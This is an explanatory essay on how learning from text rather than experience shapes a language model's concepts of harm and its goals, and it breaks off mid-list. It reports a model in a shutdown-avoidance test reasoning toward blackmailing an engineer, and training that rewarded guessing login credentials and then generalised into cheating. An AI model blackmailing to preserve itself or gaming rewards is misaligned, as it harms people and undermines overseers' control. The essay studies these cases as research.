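# Learning from selected text instead of lived experience, and what it does to an AI model's concepts and goals

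## What a child and a language model each learn from

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns from an enormous body of text to predict what text comes next. Most of what it can tell a user about people, such as what frightens them or what they count as cruel, comes from things people wrote. Children learn the same things mainly by living among people, starting years before they can read. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. One question is whether a system that has learned about harm mostly from writing has the same idea of harm as a person. Another is how the way a system learns may affect what it ends up trying to do. Both questions matter for *value learning*, the project of getting a machine to infer from evidence what people value and to act on it.

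*Lived experience* is what a learner itself perceives, does and feels, including the consequences of its own acts. *Selected text* is text that reaches a model only after people noticed something, wrote it down and published it, and developers kept it. A *concept* is whatever lets a learner sort cases, draw inferences and act consistently when dealing with a kind of thing. This definition deliberately requires neither words nor consciousness, so both a one-year-old and a program can have concepts.

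The concept of hurting someone on purpose combines harm and intention, which often occur separately. A boy who trips and knocks his sister over has harmed her without meaning to. If he swings at her and misses, he meant to hurt her but didn't. Anyone who has the concept must be able to tell these two cases from each other and from deliberate harm, even though nobody can see an intention directly.

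### The child

A two-year-old wants a toy truck and bites the boy holding it. The boy screams and drops it. Her father's face changes. He takes the truck away, tells her that biting hurts, and tells her to look at the boy crying. A week later, another child bites her. The week after that, someone steps on her hand. It hurts about as much as the bite, but this time an adult comforts her and tells her that the person didn't mean it, and nobody scolds him.

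In these episodes the child hears words while experiencing the things they are about. The *grounding* of a word or concept is its connection to the things, perceptions, actions or feelings it is about. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) describes how sight, sound, touch, taste and smell ground language for children by giving many words something concrete to refer to. For the girl in the example, "hurt" refers to a bitten arm and a screaming boy, and also to something she has felt herself.

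How adults talk to her also matters. Michael Frank, a Stanford psychologist who studies how children acquire language, contrasts two kinds of talk in *The future of language learning*, a Stanford Engineering podcast interview. When parents discuss a credit card bill across the room, they talk fast about something the baby can't see, so she can learn little from it. When they talk to her about the toy in her hands, they use short, repetitive phrases, point to the toy, and look at it with her. A scolding right after a bite helps her in a similar way.

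Children also seek information. In one experiment Frank recounts, researchers set out a ball and another toy, asked the child to look at the ball, and then asked for "the blicket", a made-up word. They studied whether children turned to the adult for help. Frank says younger children may only look puzzled, while older ones may ask, point, or guess and wait for a sign that they were right. A child can also seek information about harm, by poking a sibling a little harder to see what happens.

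Some of a child's evidence is second-hand. Children hear about wolves, poison and war long before they encounter any of them, and most adults never encounter some of them. But children connect the words for these distant harms to a concept of harm that began with bites and bruises.

### The model

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, its *weights*, whose starting values encode nothing about the world. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of its training, it learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which documents a family of models whose weights anyone may download, gives a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens.

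Suppose a passage runs "He says it was an accident, but I saw him push her on", and the next word is "purpose". The training procedure computes a penalty from the probability the model gave to the token that actually came:

penalty = −ln p(next token | all the tokens before it)

If the model gave "purpose" a probability of 0.02, the penalty is about 3.9, compared with about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5. The procedure then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats the process on more text.

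Millions of passages in a language model's training text mention people hurting each other, including court reports, novels, advice to parents, arguments on internet forums and histories of massacres. To predict them well, it helps to register that "accident, but" introduces a disagreement about intention, or that a person who believes a shove was deliberate will probably be angrier than one who does not. Much of the dispute is about whether learning such regularities amounts to having the concept of harm. No step in pretraining makes harm something to avoid, because the penalty depends only on how well the model predicts the text. The penalty is equally low for a good prediction of a scene in which a torturer succeeds and one in which somebody stops him.

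This stage produces a *base model*, a model that has been pretrained but has had no later training. It continues whatever text it receives, so if it is given the opening of a condolence letter or a blackmail letter, it will tend to write more of that letter.

Developers then *post-train* the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, ratings and rewards until it behaves as they want. Some of the changes are mundane. Google DeepMind explains that in the Gemma 4 family, the pretrained version ends its output with a marker for the end of a text, while the post-trained version uses a marker for the end of a speaker's turn, because it now takes part in a conversation. Other changes affect the model's character. The developers removed post-training examples that were toxic or unsafe or in which the model misidentified itself, and added examples of hedging and refusal so that it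 would make up fewer facts.

The correction a model gets about harm, in particular, can be quite unlike a father's. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wanted a way to supervise systems as they grow more capable. Its *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a method for making an assistant harmless without any person labelling harmful outputs. People supplied a list of written principles. The model produced answers, criticised and revised them, and then trained on the revised versions. In a later phase, a model also judged which answers were better, and those judgements supplied the reward. Unlike in the example of the girl and the truck, nobody in this process gets hurt or reacts, and the lesson about harm consists of text about other text.

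The phase that uses rewards is a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a system acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the rewarded action. The actions can be answers in a conversation, but developers now also have models write software or operate a computer in simulated tasks. This training can teach behavior nobody intended. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one 2026 model, that some of its computer-use tasks had accidentally rewarded guessing login credentials, and that related cheating then appeared in tasks outside the training set. The company removed the faulty tasks from future training runs.

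That episode raises the question of *goals*, meaning outcomes that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, not just ones it can describe. A base model can describe the goals of a saint and a poisoner equally well. Getting past a login screen comes closer to being a goal in this sense if the system keeps doing it across different tasks, whatever it would write about the ethics.

### How pure the text learner still is

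The contrast so far has been between a child who learns through a body and a program that learns from text. This simplifies how leading systems in 2026 learn in at least three ways.

Models now train on more than text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that the training data for Claude Opus 5 included more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than 1 billion images, but no audio or video. Both figures are the highest ranges on the disclosure form, so the real amounts could be far larger. Google DeepMind pretrained Gemini 3 Pro on audio and video as well, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. One of the Gemma 4 models takes in raw image patches and 40-millisecond slices of sound without separate components to interpret them first. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) published details of Gemini Robotics ER 2, which accepts video and sound, answers in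 text, and is meant to improve reasoning about space, time and physical situations.

Models now also write much of the training text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on post-training, Lambert recalls that human-written answers and human ratings were once the only workable material for this kind of training, and that far cheaper machine-written data spread as models improved. Anthropic's disclosure for Opus 5 lists machine-made text and images, some from models the company has never released. It also lists conversations with users who allowed their use, and physical texts that the company acquired.

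Post-training has become a mixture too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence used at Anthropic. A base model first trains on machine-written documents about Claude's constitution, which states the values the company wants the model to have, and on invented stories of AI systems behaving well. It then trains on example conversations, including some in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. After that, it goes through reinforcement learning on a varied set of tasks.

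Some of these additions narrow the gap between the model and the child, but none closes it. Images and sound plainly weaken the claim that models learn from words alone, but someone chose to take and post each photograph on the web, so photographs are selected just as text is. Machine-written text is even further from anyone's experience than human writing. Reinforcement learning shares part of what lived experience means, because the system acts and something follows from the act. But the result is a score that developers designed, and the other people in a simulated task are usually simulated too, whereas when a child bites someone, there are consequences that no one had to specify beforehand.

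Outsiders cannot tell how much of a model's training comes from text. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's disclosure, concludes that the company's summaries describe the training data only at a high level. The pure text learner is therefore still useful as a limiting case, because it isolates what text can teach. Arguments about it apply to real systems to the extent that those systems still depend on text.

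### What "shallow" can mean

People who doubt that models understand harm often call the models' concepts shallow. The word can mean three different complaints, and evidence for one may not support the others.

A concept is *thin* if it lacks detail. A learner with a thin concept of hurting someone on purpose might recognise a punch but miss a deliberate humiliation, or group a surgeon's incision with a stabbing. Researchers can test for this by giving the learner hard cases, such as accidents, failed attempts, rough games and cruel jokes, and checking whether it sorts them as people do.

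A concept can be *word-bound*, tied to other words more than to perception and feeling. Two learners could always agree on which cases count as pain, even if the word "pain" leads one to memories of pain and the look of a face in pain, and the other to "injury", "cry", "ibuprofen" and several thousand other expressions. Comparing their verdicts would not reveal this difference, and people disagree about whether it is a defect or only a different way of arriving at the same concept. The difference might appear in situations that nobody has described in writing.

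Finally, a concept can be *idle*, meaning that it is detailed and perhaps even well grounded but does not govern what the learner does. The clearest examples are human. A skilled bully knows precisely what will hurt someone and uses that knowledge to hurt them. By contrast, a toddler who has stopped biting may have a crude idea of harm, but it governs her behaviour.

Anthropic tested models in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could avoid being shut down by threatening to expose an engineer's affair. In a sample of reasoning that Kutasov and colleagues reproduce, the model has enough of the concept of blackmail to write that using the information "could be considered blackmail". It calls the matter an ethical grey area and decides to use the information anyway because its assigned goal comes first.

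The same researchers worried that a model trained on documents about its constitution might memorise them without adopting its values. They compared several experimental models and found that those which recalled the constitution better also tended to do better on open-ended questions about values and on the blackmail test. This is evidence against the idea that a model's knowledge and behaviour are wholly unconnected. It does not show that knowledge alone caused the better results, since these models had all been trained further on conversations.

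### Three views and where they part

Three broad positions compete over what follows from learning this way.

- Text is enough: human writing carries so many traces of how people live, feel and judge that a system which predicts it well enough will acquire much the same concepts as people have.
- Concepts need experience: words get their meaning from perception, action and feeling, so a learner without these has something different from a human concept, however fluently it talks.
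- Knowing human values is not the same as having them: a model may understand harm perfectly well, from text or from anything else, and still not aim at avoiding it.

The last of these views is compatible with either of the others, since it concerns idleness, while they concern thinness and word-boundness. The disagreement between the first two depends on several factual questions. Children need far less language than models do, which may be because they have a better source of evidence or only because they start out better prepared to learn. Writing leaves out much of what everyone takes for granted, and it is unclear how much of that a model can recover. It is also unclear how far descriptions of colour, pain or touch can substitute for the senses, and whether models track what people believe and intend or only the phrases that usually accompany those states.

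The parties divide differently over goals. If pretraining already inclines a model towards some kinds of conduct, choosing its training text is part of its moral education. But if rewards in post-training mostly determine its goals, a model could have a flawless concept of harm and still pursue something else without using it. Whichever of the three views is right, researchers working on value learning also need to know how closely a machine's concept of harm must match the human one before it is safe to have the machine act on it.

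## The view that text is enough

People who hold this view argue that what people write depends on what they believe and want, so a system can guess the next word better if it works out something about the writer. If it does this for millions of writers, and for the people they describe, it should end up with real concepts of agents, intention and harm.

### Predicting text by inferring the writer

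Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrates the first step with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe a set of propositions A, others believe a set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one unnamed author, who writes only what they believe. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, so a model couldn't predict it from a single picture of the world. Within an article, though, the opening propositions are evidence of what kind of author is writing, which limits what can come next. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 such articles. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, identified the kind of author 98% of the time, although the training text never mentioned authors. When Andreas set the model's internal state to its average for articles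 by A-believers, the model wrote like an A-believer 89% of the time.

The argument also has an exact form. Suppose that text comes from a source with several hidden states, and that the current state s determines how likely each next token is. The best possible prediction is then

P(next token | text so far) = Σₛ P(next token | s) × P(s | text so far)

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) explains that optimal prediction consists of estimating how probable each hidden state is and knowing what each one tends to produce. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) points out that even if a difference between two states doesn't affect the very next word, it will eventually matter for some next token if the states lead to different text at any later point, so a model can't ignore it and still predict optimally.

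Andreas takes the hidden state behind human writing to be the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. Together these lead the writer to want to communicate something, and the model is given only the resulting words. To continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", the model has to estimate what else a person with this odd belief would believe, because averaging over everyone who has written about vegetables won't help.

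The same applies to characters in a story:

*Before work, Ines moves the dog's pills from the blue tin to a drawer and fills the tin with mints. Her brother Teo is still asleep. At noon he remembers that the dog needs a pill, and he reaches for the*

The pills are in the drawer, but the next word is "tin". A model that tracked only where things are might give "tin" a probability of 0.05, for a penalty of about 3.0. One that tracked what Teo believes might give it 0.9, for a penalty of about 0.1. Now suppose the dog falls ill and Ines asks Teo what he gave the dog. He will say something like "Just her pill." That is false, and a model can predict it only by tracking his mistake. The mistake also makes the dog's illness an accident, so whether Ines thinks him careless or cruel will depend on it.

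The argument so far applies to an ideal predictor, and it needs further premises to apply to a real one. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that learning to predict the next token does not guarantee that a model will condense what it has read into an estimate of the hidden state. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, can look back over the whole passage at each step, so it doesn't need to carry a complete summary forward. A defender can reply that the model must still work out Teo's mistake whenever a prediction depends on it. That is a fair reply about prediction, but it gives less support to the hope of finding a tidy concept of intention inside the network.

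A model might also learn a stock formula, in which someone moves an object while another person is away and that person later looks for it in the old place. The usual reply is that training text contains so many variations on false belief that one general method is easier to learn than thousands of formulas. This reply assumes that training finds the general method. Andreas acknowledges that systems learning hidden variables without labels often settle on the wrong ones, and claims only that models sometimes infer partial representations of beliefs and aims.

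The argument also assumes that a person with intentions produced the text. Andreas notes that some training text has no such author. That exception has grown since 2022 as models have written more of the training text. When a model writes a story about a bite, the hidden state behind the story is the model's own, and that model learned about biting from text.

### Meaning as relations between concepts

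A system that infers a writer is upset about a hurt dog may not understand much if the word "hurt" means nothing to it. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make this objection by imagining an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on people but couldn't pick out a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill reply in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that the objection assumes words get their meaning from the things they refer to.

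Many words don't seem to work that way. "Justice" refers to no object anyone can point at, and people can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. Even "postage stamp" is less tied to existing stamps than it seems. People would recognise something as a stamp even if it were made of glass, larger than a house or only online, as long as someone paid for it and attached it to a letter to have the letter delivered. According to *conceptual role theory*, the meaning of "stamp" lies largely in its relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery". "On purpose" would likewise get much of its meaning from its relations to "accident", "blame", "sorry" and "revenge", which appear throughout the text a model learns from.

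Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can reveal these relations because the concepts in people's heads helped to produce it. They compare this to physicists building a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity produces. They also note that mathematicians can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one. They claim only that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner could recover from text, not that text always contains enough to recover these relations.

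One objection is that a web of relations could be consistent without being about anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a reply by Mandelkern and Linzen that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy or the mathematician Peano without having perceived them, because they belong to a community that has long used those names. A model trained on that community's writing may be able to refer to them for the same reason. The reply works better for names than for feelings, because a model could use the word "pain" to refer to pain without knowing what pain is like.

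Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others. They say the same of colour and of *valence*, how good or bad something feels. Their case is therefore stronger for some concepts related to harm than for others. "On purpose" and "unfair" resemble their example of "treaty", where the abstract agreement can matter more than the paper recording it. "Hurt" is harder, because how it feels is plausibly part of what the word means, although people blind from birth know a good deal about colour. Piantadosi and Hill expect the most human-like understanding to come from adding perception and agency similar to ours.

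If meaning consists in relations between a system's internal states, as their theory holds, then someone would have to examine those states to find out whether a model's words mean anything. Neither side can settle the question by pointing to the training data, whether to the fact that it was only text or to how much of it there was.

### Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to expect a model's concepts to converge with human ones, although a model could have a rich web of concepts that is nothing like ours. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space, with some inputs closer together than others. Huh and colleagues propose that as networks become more capable, they increasingly place the same things close together, even when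 one has learned only from images and another only from text.

They think three pressures drive this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. When several representations fit the data equally well, training favours the simpler ones.

They also give a proof for an idealised world, in which every event has exactly one image and exactly one sentence, and either is enough to identify the event. Two images then occur near each other exactly as often as the two matching sentences do. A learner that tries to tell which items occur together will, up to a constant, end up with

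similarity(a, b) = log [ P(a | b) / P(a) ]

This measures how much more likely a becomes when b is nearby. The probabilities are the same for images and sentences, so the similarities are too.

Huh and colleagues point out that real sentences don't match events one to one. Words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to photograph a belief in free speech. They suggest a weaker claim, that the information two learners' sources share limits how closely the learners can agree. A photograph of a girl on the ground doesn't show whether the boy beside her meant to push her, so text is sometimes better than images for learning about deliberate harm, though a model can't recover from text what nobody wrote down.

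Researchers dispute how much models converge. Huh and colleagues compared which captioned pictures a vision model and a language model each placed close together, and agreement reached only 0.16 on a scale up to 1. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can score higher on such comparisons by chance. After they corrected for this, agreement about the overall layout largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours survived. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, answer that the correction can itself remove a trend, so they regard overall convergence as an open question. Convergence on neighbours is therefore better supported, and it might mean that different models group a shove with a slap without organising human wrongdoing as a whole in the same way.

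*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the similarity between language models to their shared design and to the statistics of language, and finds that untrained networks resemble each other more than trained ones do. Shared text can't by itself explain why a vision model would agree with a language model. But people select photographs as well as text, so the two models may agree partly because both reflect what people notice. That would weaken the claim that networks are converging on reality, but it might not be a problem for value learning, which aims to capture what matters to people.

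Models can agree with one another without agreeing with people. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility that models will converge on distinctions for which humans have no adequate description. However, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* that concepts learned from language alone match human judgements well.

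### Natural abstractions and alignment by default

The alignment researcher John Wentworth applied a similar idea to human values in *Alignment By Default*, a 2020 blog post. He observes that a simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the information about its trees but wouldn't identify them. Yet some neural networks that learn without labels have a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees. Wentworth explains this by arguing that most facts about a tree, such as the exact positions of its molecules, don't affect anything far away, because noise drowns them out. The concept "tree" summarises the facts that do. He calls such a summary a *natural abstraction*, and expects any good predictor that can't simulate every molecule to use it.

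Wentworth argues that "human" is also a natural abstraction, and that values are among the things worth knowing about a human, just as a branching pattern is worth knowing about a tree. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict, including neural networks, would end up with a simple representation of human values. If they do, a model may already have most of what value learning requires. Matthew Barnett later developed this idea, using chatbots as evidence. Wentworth remains confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but has since become agnostic about whether the values themselves are.

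Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one learner's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and each uses some hidden variable that accounts for everything connecting them. Alice can be sure that her variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, exactly when Λ meets two conditions:

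- *Mediation*: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two separated portions of gas in a sealed box. Measuring either portion gives the temperature, and once that is known, the molecules in one portion provide almost no further information about those in the other.

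Bob's variable must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. Redundancy makes Λ part of that shared information, so Bob's variable contains Λ. Conversely, Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, so Alice can be sure it contains Λ only if X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ on their own.

Harm meets these conditions only sometimes. If X₁ and X₂ are two witnesses' accounts of a boy shoving a girl, either account will probably show that she fell, but the witnesses may disagree about whether he meant it. Redundancy then fails, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Redundancy may hold for a longer record. If X₁ is what people say about the boy in spring and X₂ is what they say in autumn, each may show that he is a bully. The guarantee is therefore weakest for single disputed acts, where people most need the concept of intention.

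Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the information a concept carries. Wentworth writes in his 2025 research update, *The Plan*, that the theory has much less to offer on how a mind would represent that information. His 70% estimate was for a *simple* representation, so it still rests on judgement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably be catastrophic, raised a deeper objection in reply to Wentworth's 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He expected an AI to share human concepts for things like electrons, but not *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the inner workings of the mind using them. "Easy to understand" is one example, since an AI may have nothing like human effort. He considers human values heavily reflective too. Another commenter answered that anything that predicts people well has to model their inner workings,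 and should therefore represent their values fairly explicitly. This answer is even stronger for a language model, because nearly everything it learns to predict is human behaviour. But the same commenter saw little reason to expect the AI's own values to resemble the ones it had modelled.

Wentworth's proposal relies on later training to turn the model's knowledge of human values into goals. Any data developers collect about what people want, such as ratings of a model's answers, is only a proxy for what people value. He hopes that a system which already represents human values will use that representation to predict the ratings, instead of learning how the rating process works, flaws included. This requires data accurate enough for the model to connect it to human values but too noisy for the model to learn the process that produced it, and he concedes that no such middle range may exist.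 He put the chance of success at 10–20% if the model does represent human values, and at about 10% for the whole plan. He thought the most likely failure was a system that had learned to look as if it were doing what people want.

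## The view that concepts need experience

The people who wrote a model's training text had seen, touched or felt much of what they wrote about, but the model receives only their words. Philosophers and psychologists who think concepts need experience doubt that more text can make up for this. On their view, the model's concept of harm would still be based only on words and would miss whatever nobody wrote down.

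### A dictionary with no way out

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters to look up. Someone who already speaks a language might still manage it by drawing on that language and on knowledge of the world, as cryptologists sometimes do with ancient texts. Harnad thinks a learner with no first language could never get from the characters to their meanings. He thinks the same is true of a program that handles symbols purely by their shape, so any meaning in its output comes from the people who read it.

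One reply is to connect the symbols to the world. Harnad answers that working out what symbols refer to is nearly the whole problem, and that anyone who had done it for every word would hardly need the dictionary. His own solution starts with perception, which leaves a learner with copies of how horses look. These are enough to tell two horses apart. Experience then reduces the copies to the features that distinguish horses from mules and everything else, so the learner can name a horse. The learner can then combine names learned this way. A person who knows "horse" and "stripes" by sight, and hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra on first seeing one. Similarly, a child who knows from experience what threats and secrets are can learn "blackmail" from a sentence.

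Harnad (2024) argues that people need to learn only about 1,000 words directly and can learn the rest from definitions. *Language Writ Large*, his dialogue with the model GPT-4, describes drawing an arrow from each word in a dictionary to the words it helps define, then finding the smallest set of words whose removal breaks every circle of definitions. Many different sets of that size would work. But a model trained only on text has learned none of these words directly, so on Harnad's view definitions can't ground the rest for it. The model can teach a reader what a zebra is, as a dictionary can, but its words are "parasitic" on the experience of the people who wrote its training text. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that models avoid the grounding problem rather than solve it, because they use text written by people who had already solved it.

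The other side can also use the 1,000-word figure. If so few words could support the rest, the missing part may be small, and the images developers now add to training may supply some of it. They wouldn't supply all of it, because Harnad means learning by handling things and finding out what happens, which captioned photographs don't allow.

### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) applied a similar argument to language models. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the speaker's intent in using it, where the intent is about something outside language. They define understanding as recovering that intent from the expression. They argue that a learner who sees only expressions has no evidence about the intents behind them.

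"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) presents a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

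While A chats about her day, the octopus does well, because small talk only has to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has noticed that "coconut" and "rope" appear in the same contexts as "mango" and "nail". B used to praise A's messages about mangoes and nails, so the octopus sends praise. A finds the reply meaningful only because she assumes somebody meant it. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what any of her words refer to.

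Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on text would fail a sensitive enough test. When they described the bear emergency to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" The prediction has not held up well, since models could often answer questions like the one about the catapult plausibly, as Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). Bender and Koller had argued that no amount of text would be enough, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That is a good argument against a system that memorises replies, but not against one that infers what writers believe and want, as Andreas proposed.

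Their claim that such a system has no access to meaning is harder to test. They considered what would follow if a program trained on separate collections of text in two languages learned to translate as well as one trained on matched translations. They wrote that this would seem to contradict their claim unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding. But if they can explain any success by saying the task didn't require understanding, no performance could count against the claim.

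Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, without ever seeing what any program does when it runs. They think it would be absurd to expect this model to execute a program. Colleagues objected that the code includes unit tests, which state what output a piece of code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could get partial grounding from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Writing about people contains something similar when it records what someone did and how another person reacted. Training a model to predict the reaction pushes it to learn how to use such records, even if no developer explains them.

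Bender and Koller also cite research on children. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word from an adult attending to the same object, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. Infants learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart when they heard them from a visiting speaker, but not when they heard them on television. These results are good evidence about how children learn, but they don't show that every learner must learn that way.

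### Which kinds of grounding a text model could have

Part of the dispute comes from using one word for several things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds of grounding, which for "hurt" might look like this:

- *Referential* grounding connects the word to actual injuries and pains.
- *Sensorimotor* grounding connects it to a learner's representations of perceiving and acting, such as the sight of a bruise or the movement of pulling away.
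- *Relational* grounding connects it to other words, such as "wound" and "sorry".
- *Communicative* grounding comes from speakers settling what they mean, as when a doctor asks whether "hurts" means a sting or an ache.
- *Epistemic* grounding connects it to a store of knowledge, such as a medical database.

A text-trained model has plenty of relational grounding and can have some communicative and epistemic grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other kinds connect representations to other representations. A web of words could be coherent and still fit some other world, so something outside the web has to connect it to this one. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) replies that the structure of text already carries implicit grounding, since systems trained separately on text, images and sound develop similar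 internal structures. That similarity makes it easier to match the web to the world, but an outside researcher's ability to find the match doesn't mean that the model itself uses it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière say that sensorimotor grounding doesn't solve the problem either. They imagine that millions of people have a *sensorigraph*, an implant that records everything a person senses and does from birth, and that a network trains on the recordings by predicting what comes next. The network would link "hurt" to bruises, cries and flinches, but it would still have learned by predicting recordings of other people's lives. The recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as a difference of degree.

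The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for an internal state to refer to something. The state must carry information about that thing through a causal connection, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Smoke meets only the first condition, because it carries information about fire but nothing selected it for doing so. Brain cells that respond to edges meet both, because evolution selected them for detecting edges. Since that is their function, a response when no edge is there counts as an error.

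Text can satisfy the causal condition because the world affects what people write. This connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to quarks and ancient cities. In a blog post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on post-training to argue that models can meet the selection condition. If developers train a model to give accurate answers, the internal states that remain after training are there because they carry information about the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prediction alone can be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where tracking the pieces helps a model predict the next legal move. A camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

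This account gives less reason to trust a model's concept of harm than its concept of quarks. People judging an answer's accuracy can often check it against the world. Training for harmlessness usually rewards agreement with a judge's verdict, and in Anthropic's constitutional method another model supplies many of the verdicts. The states that survive training might therefore track what the judge calls harmful, which matches actual harm only as far as the judge is right. Where the judge is wrong, the model's concept of harm could be grounded and still refer to the wrong thing.

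Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but thinks the problem is still unsolved. A commenter on the blog post objects that engineers also choose the internal states of a simple industrial controller because those states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that comparison, since they don't claim that a system with grounded states understands anything. They also think a model's states may represent features of the world that match no human concept, because its training differs so much from a human life.

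### Feeling as part of the concept

Even if a model's word "pain" refers to pain, its concept of pain may lack something that a person's has. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou developed a theory of what that might be. He opposed the idea that concepts are *amodal* symbols, abstract ones that belong to none of the senses. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains that this idea leaves open how perceptual experiences could turn into arbitrary symbols. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) describes his alternative, *perceptual symbol systems*, which puts perceptual experience at the centre of knowledge.

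According to *grounded cognition*, thinking about football partly reactivates the brain states involved in seeing a pitch, hearing someone kick a ball and kicking one. Thinking about fear, pain or making a decision likewise partly reactivates the brain states involved in experiencing them. On this view, perception, action and feeling are parts of a concept, so a learner who had only read about football would lack those parts, even if it made all the same judgements as someone with experience.

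This view predicts that, among concepts related to harm, a text-trained model's concept of a burn will differ most from a person's and its concept of a breach of contract will differ least. Its concept of "on purpose" should fall somewhere in between, because people know from experience what it is like to decide to do something. Researchers can look for such differences by comparing how people and models rate words for qualities such as touch and movement.

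The theory also suggests that people can use their experience to judge harms that nobody has described to them. Someone who hears about a child sliding down a sandpaper banister can imagine how the scrape would feel. A model has to work out the injury from what it has read about skin, friction and sandpaper. It may well get the right answer, so a correct answer doesn't show what its concept consists of.

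Grounded cognition might also help explain why human concepts of harm more often influence behavior. If thinking about another person's pain reactivates a little of one's own, the thought may discourage causing it. This link is unreliable even in people, since a skilled bully can understand another person's pain and still cause it.

The main objection to the theory is that these brain states might accompany a concept without being part of it. Reading a recipe can make someone's mouth water, but they could understand the recipe without that. Studying people born without one of the senses is one way to test which explanation is right.

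### Passing on knowledge and finding things out

Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist who studies how children learn, focuses more on where new knowledge comes from. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans classed large AI models with writing and libraries, as cultural and social technologies that let people use what others have found out.

Gopnik's essay *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (The Humanist Review, July 2026) uses stories about a golem, stone soup and a digital child to show where AI still falls short of children. A golem is a clay figure that comes to life and, in many versions, escapes control. In remarks reported by the John Templeton Foundation, Gopnik says the golem story doesn't capture what current systems are doing, and prefers the stone soup story. In that folk tale, travellers claim to make soup from a stone, but the villagers supply everything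 that gives it flavour. The villagers correspond to the people who wrote and rated a language model's training material.

Children also learn by imitation, but Gopnik argues that imitation would have no point if each generation didn't also innovate (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). Her team showed four-year-olds on-screen machines that lit up for only some combinations of virtual blocks, and the rule varied between machines. A child can't look up how a newly invented machine works, but can find out by trying the blocks.

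Trying things can reveal causes that watching can't. Suppose a neighbour hears two children through a wall. On 20 evenings out of 100, the girl teases her brother and he cries. On the other 80, she doesn't tease him and he doesn't cry. At least two explanations fit:

- Teasing makes him cry, and nothing else does.
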